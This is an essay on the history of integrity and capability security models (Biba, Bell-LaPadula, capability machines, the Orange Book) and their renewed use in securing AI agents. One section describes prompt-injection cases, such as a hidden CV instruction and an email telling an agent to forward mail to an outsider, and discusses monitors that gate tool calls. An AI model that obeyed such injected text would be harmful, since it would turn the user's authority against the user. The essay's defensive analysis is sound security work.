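# Why Formal Integrity and Capability Security Models Saw Little Adoption, and What AI Agents Inherit

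## Integrity labels, capabilities and what counts as adoption

Access control is the part of computer security that governs what each program on a shared machine may read, change or run. It became a subject in its own right in the 1960s, when time-sharing put many users' programs and data in one computer's memory at the same time. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the first authoritative statement of the problem to a 1967 conference, where Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency argued that a secure system has to treat its users' programs as hostile.

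Over the following decades, computer scientists developed formal models that limit what a program can do, whatever its code attempts. Some label data and programs and restrict the flow of information between labels. Others give each program a set of unforgeable references, called capabilities, and let it act only through them. Few organisations ever ran either kind in full, though weakened versions now protect billions of phones and computers. Since 2023, designers of AI agents have revived both because nobody can vouch in advance for how an agent will behave, a problem Peters would have recognised. What kept the models out of general use the first time, and does it still?

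### Subjects, objects and the reference monitor

The models divide a computer into subjects, which are running programs, and objects, such as files, which hold information. Each subject runs on behalf of a user. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) strictly distinguishes users from subjects, because one person can run many programs with different rights. For example, an officer cleared to top secret may log in at the secret level, and every program the officer starts in that session has only secret-level access. The access matrix represents all the rights on a system as a table, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells.

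Something must consult the table before each access. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor that checks every reference a running program makes to data, other programs or devices against the user's authority. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for analysis and testing to show that it is correct. The size condition was the hardest to meet because operating systems then ran to 100,000 instructions or more, much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, and Anderson saw no practical way to validate it all. With a small monitor enforcing the access rules, the rest of the system could be badly written, or even malicious, without breaching them.

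### Mandatory rules and the lattice of labels

On most computers, the owner of a file decides who else may use it. This is called discretionary access control, and Sandhu uses an example to show why it cannot contain a hostile program. Tom lets Dick read a confidential file but does not want Harry to see it. Dick edits his documents with a text editor that Harry supplied. The editor works well, but it also copies Tom's file into a new one and grants Harry the right to read the copy. The operating system allows this because the editor runs with Dick's rights, and Dick may create files and share them. Under mandatory access control, the system or its administrator sets the rules, and neither users nor their programs can override them.

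Mandatory rules usually refer to labels. In military practice, a label combines a level (unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret) with a set of categories, such as the projects a document concerns. These labels form a lattice, meaning that some labels rank above others and any two have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The join takes the higher of the two levels and includes every category from both labels. If someone combines a secret document about project A with a top-secret one about project B, the result is top secret and belongs to both projects. Four levels and eight categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, though a military lattice that Sandhu reproduces used only 21. *Security theory for data flow and access control* (2025) argues that most systems could drop the requirement that joins always exist and work with a plain partial order.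 Joins are useful, for example, in software that tracks data through a program, because every combined output needs a label.

Joins only add restrictions, so a program that reads widely ends up with a very restrictive label, and so does everything it writes. In the *Multilevel security* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson warns that without care everything ends up in the highest compartment. Researchers call this label creep. The remedy is a deliberate, checked exception, either declassification, which lowers the secrecy label of data, or endorsement, which raises its integrity label.

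The other models were responses to one that David Bell and Len LaPadula proposed in 1973. Its two rules protect secrecy. A subject may read an object only if the subject's label is at least as high as the object's (no reading up), and may write to an object only if the object's label is at least as high as the subject's (no writing down). The write rule stops Harry's editor from leaking Tom's file to him. If Tom and Dick hold secret clearances and Harry has none, the editor can copy what it read from Tom's file only into files labelled secret or above, which Harry cannot open. But the model still allows an unclassified program to overwrite a secret file, because its rules only prevent disclosure.

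Integrity concerns protection against damage, and Kenneth Biba derived rules for it by reversing Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a design for programming agents, associates confidentiality with who may observe the data and integrity with what sources influenced it. An integrity label records how much someone trusts data or a program not to be corrupted or controlled by an attacker. Integrity can vary independently of secrecy. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes on Biba, gives the example of information from a spy, which may be highly sensitive but quite unreliable. The notes also point out that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce false data without reading anything. Secrecy rules can therefore treat every program as hostile, whereas integrity rules need some programs to behave correctly, and someone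 has to justify trusting them.

### Capabilities and ambient authority

Capabilities control access through the authority a program holds instead of the label on the data. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. In a system built entirely on capabilities, a program without the ticket cannot access the object.

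On an ordinary desktop system, a text editor can open every file that its user can open. When the user asks for letter.txt, the editor passes that name to the operating system, which checks the user's rights and opens the file. It would also have opened the user's tax return if the editor had passed that name. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it and has because of who is running it. If the user instead picks letter.txt from a menu drawn by the operating system, which then gives the editor a reference to only that file, the editor can read and change the letter but cannot reach the tax return. Whoever wrote the editor, its code can damage only the letter.

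Under the object-capability model, every program gains authority only through references to objects, which another program gives it at creation or passes to it later. Because one reference both names an object and grants its use, capabilities help against the confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its own authority. Capabilities alone do not track a file's contents after a program reads it. For example, an editor that holds a private letter and a network connection can send the letter out. Information-flow control addresses this by tracking labels on data as it moves and checking them before any data leaves.

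### AI agents and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines the term this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads email, writes a file or sends money.

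Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the tool-calling loop in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The surrounding program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a structured request to call a tool with particular arguments. The program makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Because the model executes nothing itself, a reference monitor fits naturally between its request and the execution. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) puts a trusted runtime monitor there to allow or deny every tool call.

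An agent receives the user's request and the text its tools return in the same conversation, and prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants text in data the agent reads to steer it into acting for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that LLMs will get an equivalent, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no separate channel for instructions.

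Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise project emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outsider. The harm is a leak, but the cause is a failure of integrity, because a stranger's text controlled how a trusted agent used its user's authority. They propose marking the email as low-integrity data and refusing consequential actions in any context that contains it. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an action may go ahead only if the model's decision to take it rests exclusively on inputs from trusted sources.

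*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) pairs this rule with a join under which data derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. One web page is then enough to taint the conversation it enters. This is label creep again, and an agent's whole job is often to read text written by strangers. The approach also depends on trust that, according to Purdue's notes, someone must justify. These designs all trust the model that plans the agent's actions, yet Costa and colleagues concede that LLMs misread their users' intentions even when every input is sound. Integrity labels don't protect against such mistakes.

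### Four degrees of adoption

Whether a model "saw little adoption" depends on what one counts. It helps to keep four degrees apart.

| Degree | Test |
|---|---|
| Available | A product contains the control, and a customer who wants it can switch it on. |
| On by default | The control runs on an ordinary installation without anyone choosing it. |
| Enforcing | The control blocks whatever breaks its rules. Logging, warning or asking the program to comply does not count. |
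| Enforcing the full model | The blocking extends to all the subjects, objects and operations that the model covers, with no weakening of its rules. |

The degrees do not always come in this order. A ministry may enforce a control that is off in every other copy of the product, while another control may run everywhere by default but only write to a log. "The full model" must also allow for exceptions. Ross Anderson points out that most real applications need some trusted program that is allowed to break the rules, such as the word processor an analyst uses to cut a top-secret document down to secret. It seems fair to say a system implements the full model if such exceptions are few, explicit and confined to programs that someone has checked.

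Whether these models saw little adoption depends on what counts as adoption. According to Ross Anderson, all the major operating systems, including Android, iOS and Windows, now use mandatory access control to protect core components against tampering by malware. Measured by number of devices, that is enormous adoption. Multilevel security, the purpose for which researchers first developed mandatory access control, is still largely limited to military and intelligence systems, and even there, he reports, designers now generally handle compartments with discretionary controls.

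For agents, the most important distinction so far is between written rules and enforced ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in production systems and found that 5 rely on the model to obey instructions in its prompt. Such a policy may be present in every session and still not be enforced, because injected text can override it. The same survey found no production system that let users see or set trust labels.

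### Why adoption might fail

Six explanations for the low adoption recur, and each predicts a different history. Annotation burden is the work of writing and maintaining the labels, types or policies that a model needs. This work is more than clerical. Kim and colleagues note that fetching a public web page is harmless unless the address itself contains confidential data, so a fixed list of permitted sites will be either too loose or too strict. If this burden determined adoption, the models should have spread where one vendor could write the labels once for millions of machines, and failed where every programmer or user had to write their own. Poor usability is the difficulty that the rules create for the people who work under them, whoever wrote them. Ross Anderson quotes the US diplomat Kurt Volker, who texted from his personal phone because he could not get into the government one. If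 poor usability was the cause, vendors should have shipped controls that people then evaded or switched off.

Incompatibility with existing software is a serious obstacle to adoption. Ross Anderson writes that most applications need to be rewritten or at least modified before they can run on a multilevel system. A program's label can rise while it is running, and the program may then lose the right to write to its own temporary files. In 1972, James Anderson predicted that a study would find it neither economically nor technically feasible to rebuild the Air Force's existing operating systems. If incompatibility was the obstacle, new platforms should have adopted the models more readily than old ones, because they had no old programs to preserve. James Anderson also warned that software checks on the operating system's own memory references would slow most machines of the day considerably.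 That problem should have shrunk as hardware improved.

The cost of assurance is the cost of showing that a monitor is correct, beyond the cost of writing it. Peters guessed in 1967 that a properly designed monitor would cost at most about 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one. According to Ross Anderson, the US Department of Defense spent several billion dollars on multilevel security research from about 1980 to 2005. The two figures measure different things, but Peters's guess looks optimistic given the later spending. The remaining possible explanation is weak incentives. Perhaps nobody who could have paid for assurance had enough reason to. Buyers can hardly tell a verified system from an unverified one, and a vendor that skips verification ships sooner. MacKenzie and Pottinger conclude that market forces undercut the effort to build high-assurance systems. If they are right,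 government purchasing rules should have helped for as long as governments followed them.

These causes reinforce one another. Having to rewrite software raises the price of adoption, and a higher price weakens the incentive to adopt, so no single cause is likely to explain every case. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers also avoided capability systems partly because they misunderstood them, for example by believing that nobody can revoke a program's access once it holds a capability.

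## 1966–2003: Capability computers and the object-capability model

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced capabilities in 1966, in a design for computers that would run many people's programs at once. In *Thinking About Capabilities*, Shapiro (2004) credits them with coining the term. By 2003, universities and companies had built the idea into processors, operating systems and programming languages. Several of these systems worked well, but few lasted.

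### Storing, passing, narrowing and revoking

In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the operating system keeps a numbered list of capabilities, the C-list, for each running computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records whether the computation may read, write or execute it. To read from a segment, the program gives the entry's position in the list, and the system checks the rights and follows the pointer. The program cannot forge a capability because it cannot write to the list, and giving a position with no entry causes an error.

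A debugger can, for example, run a faulty program by creating a new computation and copying capabilities into that computation's C-list one at a time. It can narrow the capabilities it copies, such as by granting only the right to execute a segment that it can itself read and write, but it cannot grant a right it lacks. If the program misbehaves, the debugger can stop it and delete entries from the program's C-list. Unrelated programs call each other through protected entry points. The called routine runs with its own C-list, so it can update a shared database that the caller cannot access directly.

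Revocation was the weakest part of the design. A computation could take capabilities back from another computation it had created, and an owner could end everyone's access by deleting the object. But Dennis and Van Horn listed no operation for withdrawing a capability from one unrelated borrower while others kept theirs. Their design also used names and identities. A program could turn any user's name into a capability for that user's main directory and use it to reach whatever the user had marked as open to everyone.

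### Five machines

*Capability-Based Computer Systems* (Levy, 1984) traces the machines that followed. The first to work was the System 250, which the British company Plessey built to control telephone exchanges. According to the book's chapter *The Plessey System 250*, Plessey had not planned a capability machine. Jack Cotton at Plessey took the idea from a draft of a book on time-sharing that its author, Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University, had sent the company. The exchanges needed a mean time between failures of 50 years. Up to eight processors shared one memory, and capabilities kept a fault in one processor from damaging the others' work.

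A stored capability on the System 250 held access rights and an index into a central table of segments in 24 bits. When a program loaded the capability into a register, the hardware fetched the segment's address and length from the table and checked later accesses against them. For speed, Plessey let five registers keep their contents across a procedure call, even though this let a procedure use any capability its caller had left there. British military communications systems still used the machine in 1984. Levy attributes its success to its narrow purpose, which presumably also meant that Plessey did not have to support old programs written by others.

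Wilkes and Roger Needham began building a capability computer at Cambridge in 1970. The machine, called CAP, ran from 1976 and was still in use when Levy wrote, both for research and as a general computing service. Its REFINE instruction narrowed a capability to fewer rights or to part of a segment. Each capability referred to an entry in a table belonging to its process, and that entry referred to a capability of the parent process. The parent could therefore cut off the child's access by changing that capability.

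*The Cambridge CAP Computer* reports that this indirection required four extra memory references for each word an ordinary user process accessed, though a store of 64 recently used capabilities avoided most of them. Exchanging capabilities between processes was also difficult, because each capability could be interpreted only through its own process's table. The designers had wanted a deep tree of processes, each supervising those below it, but they used only two levels and later decided that they had overemphasised the tree.

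Carnegie-Mellon University's Hydra was an operating system for C.mmp, a computer that joined up to 16 minicomputers to one shared memory. The minicomputers had no hardware for capabilities, so Hydra handled them entirely in software. Every procedure ran with its own C-list, which Hydra had to build and check at each call. This took over 35 milliseconds, according to *The Hydra System*, so a processor could make fewer than 30 calls a second even if it did nothing else. Programmers who wanted speed had to limit calls by writing large procedures with broad rights, the opposite of what the designers intended.

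Hydra also let a caller limit what a procedure did with the capabilities it received. The caller could remove the right to modify an object, or the right to keep a capability after the call ended. A further restriction stopped the procedure from saving information anywhere except in objects the caller had supplied for the purpose. Cohen and Jefferson's *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* presented the system's mechanisms as solutions to several known problems, including confinement (keeping a program from leaking what it has received) and revocation. But some procedures could not work under such restrictions, and callers often had trouble predicting their effect.

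Carnegie-Mellon's own programmers never came to prefer Hydra. Levy quotes Butler Lampson and Howard Sturgis, who had built an earlier capability system at Berkeley and admitted that they "drastically underestimated" the work of making a kernel usable by ordinary programmers. Levy thinks Hydra's developers made the same mistake. The university dismantled C.mmp in March 1980.

IBM announced the System/38 in 1978 and delivered it to business customers in 1980. The machine stored its capabilities, which IBM called pointers, among ordinary data. Every 32-bit word of memory had a hidden tag bit, and a pointer took up four words and was valid only while all four tags were set. An ordinary instruction that altered any part of a pointer cleared a tag and made the pointer invalid. The CHERI processors later used tagged memory again.

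*The IBM System/38* describes two kinds of pointer. An authorized pointer carried its own access rights and worked as a true capability, but nobody could revoke it. An unauthorized pointer carried only the object's identity, and the machine looked up the running user's profile at each use, which allowed revocation but was slower. To share a tree of segments through unauthorized pointers, a user had to authorize each recipient for each segment. IBM later moved away from authorized pointers in the System/38's successor, the AS/400. The product line prospered, but with user profiles as its main form of access control.

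Intel's iAPX 432, released in 1981, was a microprocessor designed around objects and capabilities. It could not run programs compiled for Intel's other chips, and it was slow and sold poorly. The 8086 family, which had no capabilities, went into the IBM PC and its successors. The 432 also differed from ordinary processors in many other ways, so its failure is weak evidence of how capabilities alone affect a processor's speed or sales.

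### The confused deputy

The strongest practical case for capabilities came from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) dates it to about 1977 and calls his account "nearly true" because he changed inessential details. Tymshare kept a compiler in the directory SYSX and wanted it to record in a file there, (SYSX)STAT, which language features customers used. The staff therefore gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

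The compiler could also write debugging output to a file that the customer named. Tymshare stored its billing records in (SYSX)BILL, and one customer learned that name and supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the license. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The obvious fixes do not work. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It also cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because some users are entitled to write to that directory. If it instead checked a list of sensitive files, somebody would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and its user's, but some programs needed more than two authorities. When Hardy last wrote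 down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists do not solve the problem. Leaving the compiler off the billing file's access list protects that file. But the compiler has to write to STAT, so it must be on STAT's list, and a customer can then name STAT as the destination for debugging output. The operating system may therefore receive a request to record statistics in STAT and another to write a customer's output over them. Both requests come from the same compiler, running for the same customer, and both are to write to the same file. An access list records only who may do what to which file, not whose authority the compiler means to use, so it must allow both requests or refuse both.

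With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT when installing it, and customers would pass a capability for their output file instead of a name. The compiler would write statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the customer's, so a customer without a capability for BILL or STAT could not direct debugging output to either file. A careless programmer could still write a compiler that confused the two capabilities, but a customer could no longer cause the confusion by typing a file name. Miller and colleagues point out that an open file in Unix, which one program can pass to another, is nearly equivalent to a capability. A conventional system can therefore use the same fix if its programs pass open files instead of names.

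Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, provided even its directories through capabilities. Before building such systems, he and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage. He reports that the systems performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. But he gives no measurements, and he was describing his employer's product. Shapiro took the same approach in EROS, which remained an academic research system.

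### The object-capability model

The E language, which Miller and others developed for distributed programs, needed no special processor. In E, a capability is an ordinary reference from one object to another, and programs cannot turn a number or a piece of text into a reference.

Miller and colleagues explain the model with three objects, Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already has references to both, because she must send Bob a reference to Carol in a message, and messages travel only along references. Passing references therefore cannot connect two groups of objects that had no path between them. One can confine a program by controlling the references it starts with.

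In the object-capability model, an object can pass a capability only to another object it already has a reference to. Saltzer and Schroeder's comparison of a capability to a ticket leaves this out, since people can hand a ticket to anyone they meet. The comparison also treats the holder of a capability and the thing it gives access to as different kinds of entity. In the model, that thing can be a file or a program with references of its own. A programmer can therefore put a small object between a program and a file to let through only some of the program's requests, or stop them altogether.

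### Three objections to capabilities

By the 1980s, researchers had begun to argue in print that capability systems could not enforce certain basic policies. Earl Boebert made the most influential argument in 1984, about the rule against "writing down", which bars users at a high secrecy level from writing to files at a lower one. Suppose Alice works at a low level and Bob at a high one. Bob may read a low file but not write to it. Alice has a capability to write to the file, and she stores a copy of that capability inside it. Bob reads the file, obtains the capability and uses it to write secrets where Alice can read them.

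Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. KeyKOS, EROS and E kept capabilities separate from data, so a system could let data pass between levels while blocking capabilities. Shapiro and Sam Weber formally verified the confinement mechanism in EROS. The reply holds for these systems, but Boebert's argument remains valid for those that represent capabilities as plain strings of bits, such as Amoeba. Even where capabilities are separate from data, some trusted component has to know the level of each program and file before it hands out capabilities, so programs and files still have to be labelled.

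The second objection was that nobody can revoke a capability. The reply is that Alice can give Bob a reference to a forwarding object that passes his messages to Carol, instead of a direct reference to Carol, and keep the ability to turn the forwarding off. Once she does, Bob still has his reference, but neither it nor any copy he gave away reaches Carol. David Redell had described this method in 1974. Ten years later, Levy's chapter on the System/38 stated that none of the earlier machines he had examined offered revocation, although his chapter on CAP describes a parent taking access back from a child.

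The reply works only if Alice gives Bob a go-between from the start. If she gave him a direct reference to Carol, she has nothing to switch off. The go-between also adds a step to every message, though KeyKOS and EROS reduced the overhead by remembering where each chain of references led. The objection was accurate about the authorized pointers of the System/38, which Levy expected to become the most widespread machine of its kind.

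The third objection was that capabilities and access lists are equivalent, since a capability list is a row of the access matrix and an access list is a column. Miller and colleagues answer that a table of current rights leaves out the rules for changing them. Access lists usually name users, whereas a capability system can give each running copy of a program its own rights. Access lists also need a separate system of names for files, which is how the compiler came to overwrite the billing records. This answer is convincing as an account of real systems but less complete as a formal proof, because their own comparison treats only the naming problem as unavoidable for access lists. It describes the lack of separate rights for each running copy as a matter of practice.

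Not everyone accepted the paper's replies to objections about capabilities. Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, told a mailing list that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper, and invited discussion of "our failure to convince". In a 2015 mailing-list exchange, Jerry Leichter praised the paper but complained that it "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. His criticism is fair for the System/38 but less fair for the field as a whole, since Redell's method was almost thirty years old when the paper appeared.

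### Why capability systems did not spread

Hardware limitations explain much of Hydra's trouble and some of CAP's. But Plessey and IBM both built capability hardware fast enough to sell. If hardware had been the main obstacle, capability systems should have become common as computers got faster, but they were still rare in 2003.

Existing software was a harder problem. Moving a compiler that opens files by name to a pure capability system means rewriting it to accept capabilities and changing every program that starts it to supply them. The commercial successes avoided most of this work because Plessey's machine had a single job and IBM's customers wrote in COBOL and RPG III, whose compilers hid the machine's unusual design. The two university systems, CAP and Hydra, were both incompatible with other systems, but Levy credits CAP's success partly to the amount of useful software its users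 had, which Hydra lacked.

Hydra lost its hardware when Carnegie-Mellon dismantled C.mmp, and KeyKOS depended on one small company. These circumstances explain when the systems disappeared, but not why so few others replaced them.

Doubts about the theory came too late to explain the early failures. When Boebert published his argument in 1984, all five machines had already been built and C.mmp was no longer in use. The doubts could still have discouraged later designers. In an influential 1997 paper on Java security, quoted by Miller and colleagues, Dan Wallach and others called the free passing of capabilities between programs "the fundamental flaw" of an unmodified capability system. Java was among the easiest platforms of the time to turn into a capability system, because its programs already worked through object references that they could not forge.

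## 1975–1990: Biba's integrity levels and government-evaluated systems

The US Air Force, which had commissioned James Anderson's 1972 study, pursued labels instead of capabilities. In the mid-1970s it helped pay to redesign Multics, a time-sharing system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, around a security kernel. A security kernel is a small core of hardware and software that acts as the reference monitor. The Multics kernel was meant to enforce Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules. Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, an Air Force research contractor, worked out how the kernel could also protect integrity and set out his rules in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977).

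Secrecy labels could not also serve as integrity labels, because some data needs little secrecy but high integrity. Biba's example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but very few programs should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency.

Under Biba's definition, a subsystem has integrity if others can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is a good one. Someone outside the system must first establish that the program behaves properly, for example by verifying it. The access rules then stop other programs from corrupting it directly, by overwriting its files, or indirectly, by feeding it bad data or a malicious subroutine.

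### Strict, low-water-mark and ring rules

Let i(x) stand for the integrity level of x, with higher levels more trusted. Biba's strict policy has three rules:

- A subject s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o). This is "no read down".
- A subject s may modify an object o only if i(o) ≤ i(s). This is "no write up".
- A subject s₁ may invoke a subject s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁), so an untrusted program cannot prompt a more trusted one to act.

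Together, the read and write rules prevent data from reaching an object with a higher integrity level than the one it came from, however many programs handle it. If a program s₁ reads o₁ and then modifies o₂, the rules require i(o₂) ≤ i(s₁) ≤ i(o₁). If another program then reads o₂ and modifies o₃, the same argument gives i(o₃) ≤ i(o₂), so i(o₃) ≤ i(o₁). The same reasoning applies to each further program in the chain.

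The low-water-mark policy keeps the rules on modifying and invoking but permits every read. After a subject s reads an object o, the level of s becomes the lower of i(s) and i(o). The ring policy also permits every read, but levels stay fixed, and each program has to check whatever it reads. Windows later took the same approach to reading in its integrity levels, while FreeBSD's Biba module enforces the strict rules. Biba also described two looser forms of the low-water mark. One lets programs write to objects at higher levels but lowers the level of those objects. The other blocks nothing and only records how far corruption may have spread.

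Suppose a computer has three levels: High for system files, Medium for the user's documents and Low for anything downloaded. An update program running at High reads a downloaded file and then tries to modify a system file.

| Policy | Can it read the Low download? | Can it then modify the High system file? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | Yes, but it has nothing from the download to put there |
| Low-water mark | Yes, and the program drops to Low | No |
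| Ring | Yes, and the program stays at High | Yes, using anything it took from the download |
| Low-water mark for objects | Yes, and the program drops to Low | Yes, and the system file drops to Low |
| Audit only | Yes, and the kernel records the program as possibly corrupted | Yes, and the kernel records the file as possibly corrupted |

Starting the program at Medium would not help. The strict, low-water-mark and ring policies all forbid a program from writing to a file above its own level, so the program could not modify the system file, whatever it had read.

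The strict and low-water-mark policies therefore prevent the update. The ring policy allows it, but the update is safe only if the program examines the download properly. Purdue University's lecture notes attribute this difference to how far programs are trusted under each policy. The ring policy is based on the assumption that a High program can turn any input into High output, while the other two allow for the possibility that bad input may corrupt the program.

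### How labels creep

Label creep follows from the low-water-mark rule. If a program starts at level i₀ and reads objects o₁ to oₙ, its level becomes the minimum of i₀, i(o₁), …, i(oₙ), so further reads can lower its level but never raise it. An update program that reads the user's preferences, stored at Medium, can no longer modify system files. If it then reads a download, it can no longer modify the user's documents either.

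Biba called this behaviour "rather disagreeable". A program can lose access to files it needs by reading something, and the only remedy is to restart the program. General-purpose routines are also awkward to write, because the files a routine may modify depend on what the program read earlier.

A program's integrity label can drop even when all the data it reads is good. Biba's labels also have compartments, such as logistics and budget control, which work like the categories in a secrecy label. When a program reads an object, it keeps only the compartments that it and the object share. A program cleared for both logistics and budget control that reads one High file from each ends up with neither compartment and can no longer modify files in either.

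If objects can drop in integrity level as programs do, low integrity spreads through files. When a Low program writes to a Medium document, the document drops to Low, and so does the next program that reads it. Biba warned that careless programs would eventually bring every subject and object down to the lowest level of anything accessed. Secrecy labels had already been shown to drift upward. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe Adept-50, a late-1960s operating system that classified the files a job created according to the job's "high-water mark", the highest classification of the files it had opened.

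The strict policy avoids creep because its levels never change, but it puts many files off limits. Biba still recommended it because it gave the most protection, was simple enough to verify, and let a program carry on after the kernel refused a read. He conceded that some users would find it too cumbersome and suggested the ring policy for them. He also expected programming difficulties to fade as people got used to the rules.

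### What the rules leave open

Biba left the choice of levels to people outside the system. For users, he proposed starting from their security clearances, reasoning that someone trusted not to reveal information is unlikely to sabotage it. This suited the military, which had already vetted its staff, but most companies had no clearances to start from. For objects, he proposed using the damage to national security that sabotage would cause. This measures the data's importance, but the read rule depends on its quality. Purdue's notes separate the two and suggest that an object's quality should be at least as high as its importance. If an administrator labels a vital but badly compiled database High because errors in it would be disastrous, the read rule will allow High programs to use it as if it were reliable.

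The model also has no operation for promoting data. Under the strict policy, a High program cannot read a download to inspect it, and a Low program can read the download but cannot write the approved version to a High file. Any program that checks data and promotes it therefore needs an exemption from the rules, and Biba gave no procedure for deciding which programs should get one. David Clark and David Wilson built their rival model of 1987 around checked promotion.

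Such exemptions could not be rare, because most useful programs read untrusted input. Compilers read other people's source code, and mail programs read strangers' messages. Even the security kernel has to accept requests from uncertified programs. For the kernel, Biba therefore relied on the protection rings in the Multics hardware and required the kernel to copy each argument into protected memory and validate it there.

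Validating input is easy to get wrong, as a later test of Multics showed. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* collects participants' recollections of the test. In 1984, a team working for the government looked for ways to break into the system and found five flaws that would let any logged-in user take it over. Olin Sibert, a team member who knew Multics well, had been confident that they would find none. In one case, the system used a number from the user's program to choose where in protected memory to write, after checking that the number was not too small but failing to check whether it was too large. Sibert considered all five flaws to be coding errors and thought the design was sound, but the ring policy depends on the code as much as the design.

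### The Orange Book

The Multics kernel that Biba wrote for never appeared. Funding collapsed in 1976, partly because some senior Air Force officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. Steve Lipner, who had managed Bell and LaPadula at MITRE and later ran secure-systems development at Digital Equipment Corporation, describes what followed in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). In the late 1970s, Steve Walker, a Department of Defense official, moved the department towards a new strategy. Instead of commissioning its own secure systems, it would publish criteria, and a centre within the National Security Agency would evaluate commercial products against them.

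The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book, came out in August 1983, and the department reissued it as a standard in December 1985. It had six classes besides class D, which was for products with minimal protection. Lipner gives the number of evaluations completed in each of the six.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 |
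|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary access control | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | Auditing, and no leftover data in reused storage | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels and mandatory rules | 4 | 24 |
| B2 | A formal policy model and a search for hidden channels between levels | 2 | 4 |
| B3 | A trusted core with little besides security functions | 0 | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 1 | 3 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and the totals include repeat evaluations of new versions and a few databases and network components. In 1990, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP were still the only general-purpose operating systems to have reached B2 or above. The Orange Book was written in the expectation that vendors would enter at C2, add labels for B1, nicknamed "training wheels", and then move on to the higher classes, where the serious work lay.

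The mandatory rules in the B and A classes protected secrecy, and no class required integrity labels. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that the military had always treated integrity as the lesser concern. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than reading them.

Government purchasing was only loosely tied to the evaluation programme. According to Van Vleck, under the directive that set up the evaluation centre, the centre's list of approved products was to have no effect on procurement, although military tenders gradually began to ask for Orange Book features. In 1987, a government committee issued a broader requirement that agencies handling national security information use C2 systems, which officials promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92". C2 does not require labels, so the government's firmest purchasing rule left out the mandatory controls that had motivated the programme.

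### Years of evaluation

Multics should have been easy to evaluate, because the centre's senior staff had written the B2 requirements with it in mind. But the formal evaluation began in December 1982 and did not produce a rating until September 1985. The evaluators found that Multics did not record successful accesses to files and lacked proper tests of its security functions. David Bell, then at the National Security Agency, looked at the paperwork and saw that nothing connected the design documents to the model he and LaPadula had written. He volunteered to work out the correspondence, function by function. Marvin Schaefer, one of the centre's senior staff, recalled that the process "made slow look fast in comparison". The final report appeared in June 1986, the same month that Multics's owner cancelled the product.

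Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network, spent five years in evaluation before it received an A1 rating in 1991. Part of the delay came from the wording of the criteria. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared an understanding of terms such as "named object" that the evaluators and vendors who had to apply them lacked. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents even for C2 products. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which Lipner reports served to satisfy evaluators and did little to guide developers.

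Earl Boebert, who had managed special Multics projects at Honeywell, identified another problem, which he called criteria creep. Evaluators interpreted the requirements in light of current threats, and the threats kept growing. A company that applied in 1983 therefore had to spend more to get the same rating than one that applied in 1981. If the centre had frozen its interpretations, it would have approved systems that were already out of date.

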